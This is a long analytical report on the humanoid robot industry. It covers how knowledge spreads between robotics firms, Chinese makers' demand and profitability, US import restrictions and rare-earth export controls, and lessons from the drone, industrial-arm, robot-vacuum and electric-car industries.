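Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) combines many benchmarks into one index, which can be used to estimate how much a lead matters. Between August 2025 and August 2026, the best system's odds of outscoring a fixed opponent rose by a factor of 2.4, so a model a year behind would still have outscored the leader on about three benchmarks in ten. In the next three months the odds rose more than ninefold, so a model only three months behind would now outscore the leader on about one in ten.

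General models, chiefly Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, account for most of the jump. Specialized robot models are still improving at about the earlier pace. Playground suspects that the AI labs have begun training their general models specifically for robots, because GPT-6.2 Astra does much better at robotics than its coding ability would predict. If so, the labs have not published their method, so rivals can see the results but cannot copy it.

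But this lead does not yet give any robot maker an advantage over the others, since all of them can rent the same model the day it comes out. The best general model also finishes just one in ten of the hardest real-robot tasks in the index, and each completed task takes about 30 minutes and costs $115.

### What rivals take from papers and weights

Knowledge spreads fastest through published work. Wu and colleagues wrote that they followed π0 in choosing which parts of the robot's input the model may use to plan a movement. They started from Qwen2.5-VL, a model for images and text that the Chinese company Alibaba gives away. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* starts from a later version of Qwen, and π0.7 starts from a Google model. Starting from these models meant that none of the companies had to teach its robot to recognize everyday objects such as cups.

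A rival can also build directly on released weights. Spatial Forcing, one of the models tested in RoboDojo, is a modified π0.5 that represents three-dimensional space better. It succeeded in 8.0% of simulated attempts, compared with 6.9% for the original. The best average score in that simulation was 13.07 out of 100 at the start of July 2026, and Xiaomi reported 20.07 later that month.

Xiaomi's paper shows that a company can publish its methods in detail and still keep its training data. The researchers describe the model's structure, the mixture of training data and how they labelled their recordings. They cut more than 100,000 hours of video into short pieces and had another Qwen model describe how the objects and grippers moved in each piece, which took about two weeks. A competitor with enough computing power could copy this procedure almost immediately. But it would still need 100,000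 hours of recordings, and Xiaomi has promised to release only code and weights.

### Staff who leave, and lawsuits against them

Engineers who change companies take unpublished knowledge with them, such as which designs failed. Ashish Kumar, a former AI lead for Tesla's Optimus, has co-founded a company that makes non-humanoid robots for skilled work in manufacturing and aerospace, according to The Information's *Former Tesla Optimus Lead is Launching an Industrial Robot Startup*. California, where Tesla develops Optimus, generally does not enforce contracts that forbid employees to join or start a competitor. Companies there have to rely on trade-secret law, which protects specific information that the owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret, but not an engineer's general skill.

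In June 2025 Tesla sued Jay Li, who had worked on sensors for the hands of its Optimus robot, and his start-up, Proception. Tesla alleged that Li had copied confidential files to two personal phones and founded Proception less than a week after leaving in September 2024, and that within five months the start-up was announcing robotic hands strikingly similar to Tesla's.

Copied files would be strong evidence of wrongdoing. The similarity is much weaker evidence, because every maker of humanoid hands imitates the same human hand, and an engineer may lawfully use what he has learned about building one. These points were never tested at trial. *Ex-Tesla Optimus engineer settles trade secret lawsuit and raises $11M* (Popa, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Li settled with Tesla and raised $11 million to sell hands to humanoid makers. World IP Review also covered the settlement in *Tesla settles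 Proception dispute as robotics tensions rise*. The lawsuit may have taken up Proception's time and money, but it did not keep the company out of the market, and Tesla's competitors will be able to buy hands from one of Tesla's former engineers.

A trade-secret suit can hurt a rival more than this. Waymo sued Uber in 2017, alleging that an engineer had downloaded about 14,000 files on self-driving cars before leaving Waymo to start a company that Uber bought. Uber settled a year later for shares worth about $245 million and agreed not to use Waymo's confidential technology in its cars. In both cases the accusation centred on downloaded files, which leave a record, and it is much harder to sue an employee who takes only what they remember.

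### What suppliers and buyers can see

Tesla publishes almost nothing about how it makes Optimus, but it buys parts in China and has to tell its suppliers a good deal. A company that makes a gear needs to know its dimensions, tolerances, material and required life. It can guess from the size of the order how many robots Tesla plans to build, and it can see from each revised drawing which part gave trouble. A contract can forbid the supplier to pass on the drawings, but the supplier's engineers will still remember what they learned about making such a part, and many of them also work for Chinese robot makers.

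Press reports also reveal production problems. The Information's *Tesla's Optimus Hits Snags in Hands, Suppliers as Scale-Up Begins* described trouble with the robot's hands and with automated equipment on Tesla's production lines, none of which Tesla had announced. Rivals learned roughly where the difficulties lie, but not how to solve them. This may still help them avoid some mistakes.

Companies that collect training data are also suppliers. Alexandr Wang, the founder of the data company Scale AI, reportedly said in 2025 that many American firms used Chinese data to train their robot models, according to The Next Web. If one contractor records the same kinds of task for several developers, the recordings give none of them much advantage.

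Once a robot is on sale, its body is no longer secret, which is why Knuhtsen and colleagues could estimate what the parts of Unitree's G1 cost. A competitor with a G1 can measure the gears, count the magnets and see how Unitree routes the cables, but it can't learn how many motors Unitree rejects or how heat treatment affects a gear's life. Outsiders can't inspect Optimus this way until Tesla starts delivering it.

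Parts makers sometimes work out how to combine their products themselves. In June 2026, Nvidia announced a reference design for a humanoid that uses Unitree's H2 Plus body, hands from the Singaporean company Sharpa, and Nvidia's own computer. A newcomer that follows the design can skip much of the work of learning which parts fit together, which is some of the knowledge that integrated firms hope to keep to themselves.

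### Patents and stock-exchange filings

A patent gives its owner a temporary right to stop others from using an invention, in exchange for a public description of it. Patent offices normally publish applications 18 months after filing, whether or not they grant the patent. Outsiders learned about the design of Tesla's latest hand this way. By the time an application is published, the company may have moved on to another design, so patents spread knowledge slowly, but they reveal designs from even the most secretive firms.

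Unitree's prospectus for its stock-market listing disclosed its output, customers, costs and manufacturing plans. Competitors could learn from it that selling to laboratories is profitable and that factories buy very little, without paying to find out for themselves, but it would not help them cut gears.

A public listing reveals most about a company's robots when they are nearly all it sells. Tesla has traded publicly since 2010 but reveals far less about its robots, because Optimus is a small part of a large business and its figures can be included in the company's totals. Figure, 1X, Generalist and Physical Intelligence are private and don't have to publish such figures.

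### What each company releases

The usual division between open and closed companies is really a division over weights and methods.

| Company | Model weights | Training data | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical Intelligence | π0 and π0.5 | Mostly private | Detailed papers |
| Nvidia | GR00T and Cosmos models | Some sets | Papers and code |
| AgiBot | GO-1 | AgiBot World, over a million recordings | Papers and code |
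| Unitree | Some models | Some G1 recordings | Code for control and training |
| Xiaomi | Xiaomi-Robotics-0; its successor promised | Private | Detailed papers |
| Generalist | None | Private, but total hours announced | Blog posts |
| Figure | None | Private | Blog posts |
| 1X | None for NEO | About 100 hours, for a 2024 competition | Blog posts |
| Tesla | None | Private | Patents and talks |

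AgiBot is the most open of these companies with its data and the only one to have released enough to train a large model. Wu and colleagues published the 39,000 demonstrations behind their benchmark, along with Robbyant's code and weights, but not the 20,000 hours of recordings used to train the model.

Open and secretive companies alike publish few failure rates. The open ones publish success rates, but usually from tests that last minutes, on tasks they chose. Nvidia and Xiaomi are no more forthcoming than Tesla about how often a customer's robot stops during a month of work. Figure, otherwise secretive, disclosed more than most when its robots left BMW's plant, including that the forearm was the part that had failed most.

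Almost no robotics company gives away its factory know-how. AgiBot came closest in 2024, when it released the drawings and code for a small humanoid, the X1. Drawings show another company what to build, but not how to test ten thousand joints a week or which supplier's bearings wear out early. AgiBot licensed such know-how to Minth for $4 million, one of the few public prices for it.

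## Whether the largest producers will find demand, profit and open markets

AgiBot had built 20,000 humanoids by September 2026, according to Global Times, so it has plenty of factory experience to license. But a company gains little from building the most robots if its customers stop ordering, competition forces prices down to cost, or foreign governments keep its robots out.

That same month, Li (2026) argued in *China's humanoid robot race, Part 1*, published in the Taiwanese technology newspaper DIGITIMES, that mass production had exceeded proven demand. According to Li, Chinese companies can build humanoids at scale but have yet to show that the robots work reliably and cheaply enough to make production at that scale profitable.

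### Customers who may not come back

Most humanoids so far have gone to customers who use them for research, entertainment or collecting training data. Even satisfied customers may stop ordering, because a laboratory or theme park needs only a limited number of robots.

yearly sales = growth in robots in use + (robots in use ÷ life in years)

Suppose these customers want 100,000 humanoids altogether, and each robot lasts four years. If they buy them over two years, makers sell 50,000 a year, about what Counterpoint projects for 2026. After that, replacements average 25,000 a year, so sales halve even though customers keep as many robots as before. Unitree's planned factory alone could make 75,000 a year, three times that replacement demand.

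Some of the demand for humanoid robots comes from data-collection centres, which gather data to train better robots for other customers. In late 2025, UBTech won contracts to equip centres in Guangxi and in Zigong, a city in Sichuan, for about 126 million and 159 million yuan. Together these made up over a fifth of the roughly 1.3 billion yuan of orders it had announced that year for its Walker humanoids. Local governments back many such centres, hoping to attract a new industry. If customers for the better robots don't appear, governments will have little reason to build more centres.

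Rental companies also bought early. After Unitree's humanoids danced on China's Spring Festival television gala in January 2025, Chinese media reported that a G1, then listed at 99,000 yuan, could rent for 10,000 yuan a day. Ten days of bookings at that rate paid for the robot, but it would take about 100 days at 1,000 yuan a day. Rental companies will therefore quickly stop buying robots if the novelty wears off and rents fall.

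In November 2025, China's main planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, said that the country had more than 150 companies making humanoid robots and warned that very similar products could flood the market and leave less room for research. Global Times now puts the number at more than 140, so if the two counts are comparable, few companies have left the industry.

AgiBot replied to the doubts in October, telling Global Times that its figures showed it could both manufacture robots steadily and "deploy them effectively". It said that supply chains, quality control, delivery and maintenance are separate challenges from building a prototype. Its revenue for the first half of 2026 was nearly twice its revenue for all of 2025. Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, told the newspaper that the industry had moved from demonstration orders and policy-backed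 pilots to genuine commercial use, but he gave no figures to support this.

AgiBot seems to have orders for the robots it builds. Market researchers' figures imply that it shipped about 14,300 humanoids in the first nine months of 2026, and the research firm Omdia counted about 5,200 in 2025. The total is close to the 20,000 it has built. But a robot counts as shipped when it reaches a rental company or a distributor, whether or not anyone uses it.

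Unitree's inventory had risen 177% to 1.02 billion yuan by the end of September, according to Gasgoo's *Unitree's First Post-IPO Earnings* (2026). That is more than its third-quarter sales of 665 million yuan, even though companies value inventory at cost and sales at the selling price. Gasgoo thinks Unitree is stockpiling parts for coming orders. That is plausible, but unsold robots would also raise the inventory figure.

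Unitree's top five customers brought in only 12% of its revenue. This protects it if one of them leaves, but it also suggests that no factory owner has yet ordered its robots on a large scale. 胡 (2026) reports in *增收不增利，宇树科技第三季度净利润环比下降49.55%* that Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, has said companies are still trying out humanoids in pilots, and that cost, technology and market acceptance limit wider use. The best evidence of lasting demand would be repeat orders from the same factories, which companies rarely publish.

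### What the accounts show

The largest producers' results for the first half of 2026 bear little relation to their size.

| Company | Revenue, million yuan | Net profit, million yuan | Net margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgiBot | Nearly 2,000 | Not announced | – |
| UBTech | 1,270 | −339 | −27% |
| Unitree | 1,152 | 274 | 24% |

UBTech and Unitree had similar revenue, but UBTech's loss was larger than Unitree's profit. UBTech also sells other kinds of robot, so the loss isn't all from humanoids. AgiBot, the industry's leader by shipments, announced its revenue without a profit figure, so outsiders can't tell whether it makes money.

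Unitree's profit fell 19% in the first nine months, to 349 million yuan, when one-off items are excluded, Gasgoo reports, while revenue grew 56% to 1,817 million. Net profit including those items rose 271% to 387 million yuan, but a one-off charge of about 349 million yuan for shares given to staff had lowered the 2025 figure used for comparison. The 2025 figures below are calculated from Gasgoo's growth rates.

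| Unitree, first nine months | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, million yuan | 1,167 | 1,817 |
| Research spending, share of revenue | 7.7% | 14.5% |
| Selling expenses, share of revenue | 6.5% | 12.7% |
| Recurring profit, share of revenue | 37% | 19% |

Price competition would show up in gross margin, which fell by about 5.7 percentage points. That accounts for roughly a third of the fall in profitability, and research and selling expenses account for the rest. Some of the marketing money went on another appearance at the Spring Festival gala. Unitree could cut both kinds of expense, but it would then fall behind in AI or lose sales to AgiBot.

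Unitree's cash flow also weakened. Its operations brought in 194 million yuan over the nine months, 55% less than a year earlier, according to 杨 (2026), in *宇树上市后首份季报*. That is only half of its reported profit, and growing inventory probably explains much of the difference. The company is in no danger, since it had 7.35 billion yuan in cash after its stock-market listing.

Investors expect this business to earn far more than it does now. On 28 October, they valued Unitree at 281.5 billion yuan (about $42 billion), over 500 times its annualized profit for the year so far.

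Tesla, Figure and 1X publish no profit figures for their humanoids, so there is little Western data to compare with Unitree's. Boston Dynamics had a net loss of about 440 billion won (roughly $300 million) in 2024, according to Hyundai's filings, but at the time it sold robot dogs and warehouse robots, not humanoids. No Western humanoid maker has yet shown that it can make a profit, so Unitree's margin, though shrinking, is still the best on record.

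### How falling costs reach the buyer

Making robots more cheaply doesn't make a company more profitable if its rivals' costs fall too. While several companies want the same customers, each has a reason to undercut the others as long as the sale still covers its costs. The price tends towards

price ≈ unit cost of the most expensive producer that the market still needs

and a cheaper producer keeps the difference between that cost and its own. Unitree's G1 shows how much could disappear. In the earlier learning-curve example, a smaller rival paid 1.2 to 1.4 times Unitree's $8,976 for parts. If competition drove the G1's price from $27,300 down to that rival's parts cost, it would sell for about $10,800 to $12,600. Unitree's margin over parts would fall from 67% to between 17% and 29%, before it paid for assembly, research or marketing. Prices of some humanoids are already falling, 胡 reports,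 and Unitree's prospectus repeatedly warned investors about competition.

Prices can fall even further when an industry has built too many factories. The owner of an idle factory has already paid for the building and machines, so it may accept any price that covers parts and wages. This happened with solar panels in 2023 and 2024. Chinese manufacturers expanded until the world could make more than 1,000 gigawatts of panels a year, while customers installed about 600 gigawatts in 2024. The price in China fell from around 1.8 yuan per watt at the start of 2023 to around 0.7 at the end of 2024. Part of that fall came from cheaper silicon and better production, and the rest came out of manufacturers' profits.

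Solar installations grew by about a third in 2024, so weak demand does not explain the largest producers' poor results. JinkoSolar shipped more panels than any other company that year and made almost no profit. LONGi lost about 8.6 billion yuan, after earning nearly 15 billion in 2022. Buyers benefited from low panel prices, but much of their saving came at the largest producers' expense.

Robots may be harder to compare than solar panels. A buyer can easily replace one panel with another of the same size and output, but a robot that already fits a warehouse's products, software and staff is harder to replace. A robot maker could also keep its margin if its robots could do jobs that rivals' couldn't, if failures cost customers so much that they cared little about price, or if its costs stayed well below its rivals'.

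Unitree's research customers give it little of this protection, since they can move their own software to a competitor's robot with some effort. The company seems to know this, because it allocated about 2 billion yuan, nearly half of what it planned to raise in its listing, to developing AI models. In September, it released WLA-1.0, a 6-billion-parameter model that anyone can download. A free model may help sell Unitree's robots, but it doesn't give customers a reason to pay more for them than for a rival's robot running the same model.

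### American barriers

The largest producers are Chinese, and the United States has started to close its market to their new robots. In July 2026, the Federal Communications Commission added foreign-made "advanced robotic devices" to a list of equipment it considers a security risk. Sellers need the commission's authorization before they import or market most electronic devices, and new robots on the list can't get it.

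The FCC's rule is narrower than a full ban. Robot models that already have authorization can stay on sale, and owners can keep using their robots, according to an FCC fact sheet (2026). The Department of War can also exempt a robot or a whole class of robots. Fenwick's *FCC Bans New Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices and Power Inverters* explains that the rule covers mobile machines, such as humanoids, robot dogs and self-driving warehouse robots. That leaves out stationary arms, so AI model labs can probably keep buying cheap Chinese ones.

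American customers can therefore still buy an authorized G1, but perhaps not its successor. This is particularly harmful to Unitree because its strength is releasing improved designs quickly. If the rule stays in place, the robots it sells in America will become outdated while Tesla and Figure release new models.

The rule names no country, although Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* says it is widely understood to target China. The FCC's public notice (2026) explains that the restriction depends on where a robot is produced, not on who produces it. AgiBot can't avoid it by having Minth make its robots in Serbia. An American startup that has its mobile robots built in China would face the same restriction.

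Sales of components may be safer than sales of whole robots, because the commission's entry for robots mentions only the robots, whereas its entry for drones also covers critical components. An American factory can probably still use Chinese actuators, though this depends on how the government defines "foreign-produced".

On 28 October, President Trump signed a proclamation accepting the Commerce Department's finding, under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, that imports of robots and industrial machinery threaten national security. The law lets a president restrict such imports. Stan (2026), in *Robot imports ‘threaten to impair the national security’, Trump says*, reports that the proclamation ordered trade talks rather than tariffs. Officials must report back within 180 days, by late April 2027, and Trump could then impose duties or quotas.

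Trump has held off on tariffs on imported robots for now and is seeking talks instead. This was the third time in about three months that he had chosen talks after a Section 232 investigation, according to 商傳媒's *美國評估進口機器人威脅國安 川普暫不課關稅尋求協商* (2026). But in August he imposed tariffs on drones and their parts, also citing national security, according to ABC News' *Trump signs proclamations imposing new drone tariffs* (2026).

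Chinese robots already face other American tariffs, according to a Politico report cited in Global Times' *US commerce secretary reportedly signals possible action on Chinese robots after review* (2026). The rates are hard to plan around because the Supreme Court struck down Trump's earlier tariffs this year and the government has been replacing them under other laws. On 25 November, it proposed new duties on China, the European Union and others over excess manufacturing capacity, according to AFP's *US Unveils Proposed Tariffs on Major Partners, Including EU and China* (2026).

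The July rule doesn't affect robots that the federal government buys. The American Security Robotics Act, a bill that senators Tom Cotton and Chuck Schumer introduced in March, would stop federal agencies from buying or using ground robots made by Chinese companies. Few agencies buy humanoids yet, so if Congress extended the ban to federally funded work, it would mainly affect universities and contractors for now.

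### When a tariff hurts the company it protects

A tariff on robots helps an American maker much less if it also covers imported parts. Suppose a Chinese humanoid costs $20,000, and an American one costs $30,000 and contains $10,000 of Chinese parts. A 50% tariff on finished robots would raise the Chinese price to $30,000, the same as the American one. If the tariff also applied to parts, the American robot would cost $35,000, and the Chinese one would again be cheaper, by $5,000.

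The Section 232 investigation covers both. It also covers computer-controlled cutting machines, grinders, presses and laser cutters, according to 凤凰网's *特朗普认定进口威胁国家安全，却暂缓加税，为制造业成本留出缓冲* (2026). Companies need machines like these to make gears and motor housings, so a broad tariff would raise the cost of building the factories the government wants. Robert Little, a former robotics strategist at the component maker Novanta, told the trade press he was especially worried about America's weak supply of sensors, actuators and precision gears, 商傳媒 reports. Companies can't build that supply within the 180 days set aside for talks.

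### China's control of magnets

China has its own trade barrier, on the rare-earth metals in actuator magnets rather than on robots. In October 2025, it announced wide export controls on these metals, then suspended them for a year after trade talks with the United States. On 9 November 2026, a day before the suspension was due to end, China extended it to 10 January 2027 while the two countries negotiate a broader deal (Business Standard, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January 10*, 2026).

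The extension gives robot makers only limited relief. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) explains that the suspended controls cover five metals, including holmium and europium, along with some processing equipment and battery materials. A separate set of controls, dating from April 2025, has stayed in force throughout. It requires exporters to get a licence for each sale of seven other metals, including dysprosium and terbium. These two help magnets keep their strength when a robot's motors heat up, as they do while it holds a box.

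In April 2025, Musk said that the licences had delayed the Optimus humanoid because China wanted assurances that the magnets would not have military uses. Magnets are a small part of a robot's cost, but a factory can't finish an actuator without them, so a delay in licensing can do more harm than a high tariff.

If the suspended controls return in January, they will also cover some foreign products made with Chinese rare earths. A robot maker that bought its magnets in Japan to avoid the Chinese licence might still need one if the Japanese supplier used Chinese metal. China refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, so robot makers would have few ways to avoid the controls.

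### Who gains if the markets split

American makers would at first gain less from the barriers than might be expected. In the earlier warehouse example, an American robot that needed one operator for every five robots could sell for about $76,000 and match the cost of a G1 with a full-time operator. If the G1 were kept out of the market, the American robot would have to match only the cost of the $30-an-hour worker, and could sell for about $80,000. Keeping the G1 out would let the American maker charge about $4,000 more per robot.

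A trade barrier would benefit American makers more if Chinese AI improved. Once a G1 also needs only one operator for every five robots, an equally capable and durable American robot would have to sell for about $27,300 to compete. If the barrier kept out all Chinese robots, the American robot could still sell for up to $80,000, as long as American makers didn't undercut one another. American warehouses would pay the difference and would probably buy fewer robots.

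Chinese makers shut out of America would lose a rich market, but a fairly small one by number of robots. The United States installed almost 38,500 industrial robots in 2025, Stan notes, while China installed about 295,000 in 2024. Most of these are programmed arms, so the figures are only a rough guide to where factories will buy general-purpose robots. A Chinese company that lost American sales equal to 15% of its output would see its unit costs rise by only about 5%, assuming the 20% learning rate used earlier. But higher American wages make each robot more valuable there, so the company could lose much more than 15% of its profit.

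The barriers would also affect research, because American universities have relied on Unitree's cheap robots. Many would have to keep using old models or pay more for American ones. Nvidia's reference humanoid, announced a month before the July rule, uses a Unitree body. Laboratories elsewhere could still buy the newest robots from China or the United States.

A protected company can do well without leading the world. First Solar, the largest American panel maker, sold far fewer panels than LONGi in 2024 but earned about $1.3 billion, while LONGi lost 8.6 billion yuan. Tariffs limited First Solar's competition at home, and tax credits for American production supplied much of its profit. But First Solar makes its panels from a thin film of cadmium telluride, so it doesn't need the silicon wafers that Chinese companies dominate, whereas Tesla and Figure have no such substitute for Chinese magnets.

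## What earlier hardware industries show

People use several older products, including solar panels, to predict how robotics will turn out. Knuhtsen and colleagues base much of their case for Unitree on DJI's drones and BYD's electric cars. Healy (2026), in *The Industrialization of Embodied Robotic Intelligence*, compares open robots with Android phones and closed ones with iPhones. Factory arms and robot vacuums come up less often, although they are the only ground-based robots among these examples.

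| Product | Early leader | Who overtook it | Their first customers | Key part they developed | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer drones | Parrot | DJI | Hobbyists | Flight controller | Mostly closed |
| Factory arms | Unimation | Fanuc | Machine-tool makers | Controls and motors | Closed |
| Robot vacuums | iRobot | Roborock | Xiaomi's customers in China | Laser navigation | Closed |
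| Electric cars | Tesla | BYD, in units | Phone makers buying batteries | Battery cells | Closed |
| Smartphones | Nokia | Apple and the Android makers | Varied | Operating systems | Apple closed, Android open |

### DJI and its rivals in drones

Frank Wang founded DJI in 2006 to sell flight controllers for model helicopters. These small computers read motion sensors and adjust the motors many times a second to hold the aircraft steady. In Forbes' *Drone Overlord Frank Wang On DJI’s Milestones, Miscarried GoPro Partnership* (2015), Wang recalled that a distributor in New Zealand changed his plans. She sold 200 camera mounts a month, and 95% of her customers put them on multi-rotor aircraft, which DJI had dismissed as too weak. DJI adapted its controller for these aircraft in a few months. Customers of its main rival, the German open-source company MikroKopter, had to find their own parts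 and download the code, while DJI's controller was ready to use.

DJI launched the Phantom, a ready-to-fly drone, in January 2013. It cost $679, had no camera and flew for ten minutes, but building a drone from parts cost about twice as much. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that DJI's revenue rose from $4 million in 2011 to $130 million in 2013. The 2011 figure may be too low. According to *Bow To Your Billionaire Drone Overlord* (Mac, Shao and Bi, 2015), sales tripled or quadrupled every year from 2009 to 2014. Working back from $130 million in 2013, that would put 2011 revenue at $8 million to $14 million. If so, DJI was already growing fast before it released the Phantom, and hobbyists who bought its parts had helped fund the drone. In 2014 DJI earned a profit of about $120 million on sales of $500 million, the same margin as Unitree's in the first half of 2026.

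DJI saved a lot by making its own controller. In 2014 other suppliers still charged $200 to $400 for one, or 30 to 60% of the Phantom's launch price, even on orders of thousands. DJI later also made its own motors and camera stabilizers. A spokesman told Fulco (*For DJI, the Sky is the Limit*, 2015) that DJI's engineers could send a design to a Shenzhen factory and have a prototype the same day.

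Its American rival 3D Robotics grew out of an online community of hobbyists and made its software open source, so that outside developers could add features. It hired a contractor to build its main product, the Solo, which reached shops in June 2015. Forbes' *Behind The Crash Of 3D Robotics* reports that the Solo's satellite positioning sometimes failed, and drones flew away or crashed. The camera stabilizer also arrived two months late, so the first buyers could not take good pictures, the main purpose of owning a drone.

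3D Robotics had ordered 100,000 Solo drones, 40,000 of them after less than a month of sales. Each drone and its stabilizer cost over $750 to make and ship, so the full order would have cost more than $75 million, while the company raised $64 million in 2015. It had based its sales forecast on deliveries to shops, which could return whatever they didn't sell. By the end of that year, customers had bought about 22,000.

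DJI's price cuts then made recovery almost impossible. DJI cut the price of its comparable Phantom package from $1,300 to $1,000, while a fully equipped Solo cost more than $1,700. Reuters' *Consumer Drones Hit Turbulence While Commercial Markets Soar* (2016) reported that another Phantom fell from nearly $1,000 to about $300 within the year. By late 2016 Best Buy was selling the Solo and its stabilizer for $500, at least $250 less than they had cost to make and ship. But the Solo had missed its sales target before the deepest of these cuts, so its maker was already in trouble when prices fell furthest.

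None of this is good evidence against open software. An analyst had told Fulco that 3D Robotics was positioning itself as "the Android of drones", but Android relied on many phone makers, whereas 3D Robotics was trying to sell its own drone. ArduPilot, the autopilot software that came out of the same hobbyist community, outlived the Solo, and other companies still build drones around it. But it didn't earn 3D Robotics enough money to survive as a drone maker.

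Better-known companies did not do much better. Parrot, the French firm that led the market before DJI, announced in January 2017 that it would cut 290 of the 840 jobs in its drone division, according to *Tough drone market forces layoffs at French maker Parrot* (2017). It blamed competition and falling prices. GoPro had a famous brand and made its own cameras, but it had to recall its first drone, the Karma, because some lost power in flight. The Karma still reached second place in its price range in 2017, but GoPro left the drone market, citing thin margins and hostile regulation, as The Digital Picture's *GoPro Exiting Drone Market; Laying Off at Least 200 Employees* reported. If the humanoid market develops the same way, even the second-place company may make little money.

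DJI had manufacturing, hardware integration and a well-chosen first market, so its history supports each as an explanation for its success about equally. It can't show which of the three a robot company could do without.

### Unimation and Fanuc

Unimation, which built the first industrial robot, had a much longer lead than any drone maker. George Devol applied for the patent in 1954 and developed the robot with Joseph Engelberger. General Motors installed the first one in 1961 at a plant in New Jersey, where it lifted hot castings out of a die-casting machine. Unimation did not make a profit until 1975. Westinghouse bought it in 1983 and sold the business to the Swiss firm Stäubli by the end of the decade.

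Fanuc made controls for machine tools before it made robots. It began in 1956 as a team at Fujitsu working on numerical control, the electronics that guide a lathe or milling machine, and became a separate company in 1972. Machine-tool makers bought its controls and motors in large numbers. A robot arm needs much the same parts, so Fanuc could build one from components it already mass-produced. It also used its arms in its own factories, where its engineers could see when they failed.

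Unimation's research lead had become a weakness by then. Its big arms used hydraulics, which push each joint with oil under pressure. They were strong but leaked and were hard to control precisely. Electric motors and their electronics improved quickly in the 1970s. Unimation sold an electric arm, the PUMA, from 1978, but kept hydraulics for the heavy arms that car plants used for welding. In 1982 General Motors, its first customer, formed a joint venture with Fanuc, and the venture soon became the largest robot supplier in the United States.

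Fanuc may owe much of its success to its home market. Japan overtook the United States in car production in 1980, its electronics factories were expanding, and for much of that decade more than half of the world's industrial robots were in use there. A Japanese robot maker could sell in volume to nearby customers while Unimation was still persuading American managers to try a robot arm.

Kawasaki is a partial test of how much Japanese demand mattered. It licensed Unimation's design in 1968 and sold the arms to the same Japanese industries that Fanuc served. Kawasaki still makes robots, while Unimation no longer exists, so Japanese demand probably helped a lot. But Kawasaki's robot business is much smaller than Fanuc's, which suggests that Fanuc's controls and motors mattered too. Home demand also can't explain why General Motors chose Fanuc, or why the Swedish firm ASEA, now part of ABB,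 became one of the world's largest robot makers despite a far smaller home market.

Fanuc is known for secrecy. For years it hardly spoke to investors, and it keeps its control software to itself. This has not hurt its profits, and in the year to March 2015 its operating profit was about 41% of sales. Unimation licensed its design to Kawasaki, but Fanuc's strength came from its own work on controls, so the license does not explain Unimation's decline.

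### iRobot and the company that built its robots

Brooks and two other MIT roboticists founded iRobot in 1990, and it launched the Roomba vacuum cleaner in 2002. iRobot sold more than 50 million robots, according to *iRobot to enter Chapter 11 and be acquired by Chinese creditor* (Demaitre, 2025). Roborock, a Chinese company that started by making a vacuum for Xiaomi, was founded in 2014.

IDC (2025) estimated that iRobot had fallen to fifth place worldwide by the first quarter of 2025, with 9.3% of units. Chinese brands held the top five places over the first nine months of that year. Roborock had 21.7% of the market, and Narwal was fifth with 7.5%, according to the South China Morning Post. iRobot still said it had 42% of the American market and 65% of the Japanese one, but IDC's *Global Home Cleaning Robot Market 2025* (2026) ranked Roborock first in the United States. The two sources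 may cover different periods, or one may measure value and the other units.

iRobot had the stronger research tradition, and its research led it to the wrong sensor. It used a camera and software to work out where the robot was, while its rivals added lidar. IDC's *The Rise of Chinese Smart Vacuum Giants* (2025) says that the camera proved less consistent in real homes and lighting. Lidar had once been too expensive for a household appliance, but Chinese suppliers made it cheap. Levine expects good software to make up for cheaper hardware in robot arms. In vacuums, cheap hardware made up for the software instead.

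iRobot's founders and executives disagree about why it failed. Colin Angle, a co-founder who ran the company until 2024, blames regulators. Amazon agreed in 2022 to buy iRobot for $1.7 billion, but the two companies dropped the deal in January 2024 after European regulators signaled that they would oppose it. Gary Cohen, Angle's successor, told TechRadar that the problems began well before that deal. Helen Greiner, another co-founder, listed tariffs, debt, share buybacks and cheap Chinese lidar as well as the regulators, in social media comments collected in *Robotics industry reacts to iRobot’s bankruptcy* (Crowe, 2025).

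The figures point to the older causes of iRobot's bankruptcy. New American tariffs raised its costs by $23 million in 2025, according to Cyprus Mail's *Roomba maker iRobot files for bankruptcy protection in the US* (2025). But iRobot had already lost $145 million in 2024, when its revenue fell by 23%. Robert Little of Novanta told his followers that the company had spent more than $400 million buying back its own shares. That is more than the roughly $350 million it ended up owing Picea, the Chinese manufacturer that built its robots. Amazon's money might have kept iRobot in business, but would not by itself have improved its vacuums.

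Picea took over iRobot through its debts. By late 2025 iRobot owed Picea about $161 million for robots, and more than half of that was overdue. A Picea affiliate then bought iRobot's main loan, worth about $191 million with interest, from the investment firm Carlyle. iRobot filed for bankruptcy on 14 December 2025, and on 23 January 2026 Picea cancelled about $254 million of the debt in exchange for the whole company, according to ElevenFlo's *iRobot Corporation*. Shareholders got nothing. Little thinks iRobot's roughly 1,825 patents had given it more time but had not made it safe.

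This is only partial evidence that manufacturing mattered more than research. Little blames iRobot's distance from its factories, arguing that robots improve fastest when the engineers who design them work closely with the people who build them. But Roborock also paid another company to build its vacuums for most of its rise, so outsourcing can't be the whole explanation. IDC puts more weight on how quickly companies released new models, which for the leading brands was sometimes several a year. Picea also works with iRobot's competitors Shark and Anker, according to Fortune (2025), so it could learn from several brands at once while each brand saw only its own robots.

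China also helped its brands at home with discounts of up to 20% on some appliances. Those discounts can't explain why Roborock leads in Germany, where they didn't apply.

### BYD, Tesla and the battery

BYD is the best example of a company that started by making one part and came to make the whole product. According to Knuhtsen and colleagues, it began in the 1990s with battery cells, which later made up 30 to 40% of the cost of an electric car's parts. In 2011, when BYD put its first fully electric car on general sale in China, only 8,159 electric cars were sold there. BYD went on to make its own motors, power electronics and bodies, and now makes about 75% of its Seal model itself. In 2025 it sold about 2.3 million fully electric cars, compared with Tesla's 1.6 million.

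The analysts' account omits BYD's years of selling petrol cars. BYD bought a small carmaker in 2003, so it had factories, dealers and income from petrol cars long before electric cars were profitable. China also helped by subsidizing buyers of electric cars until the end of 2022, and BYD's home city, Shenzhen, replaced more than 16,000 diesel buses with electric ones, most of them from BYD. Buses were a good first market for a battery with limited range because they return to their depots every night.

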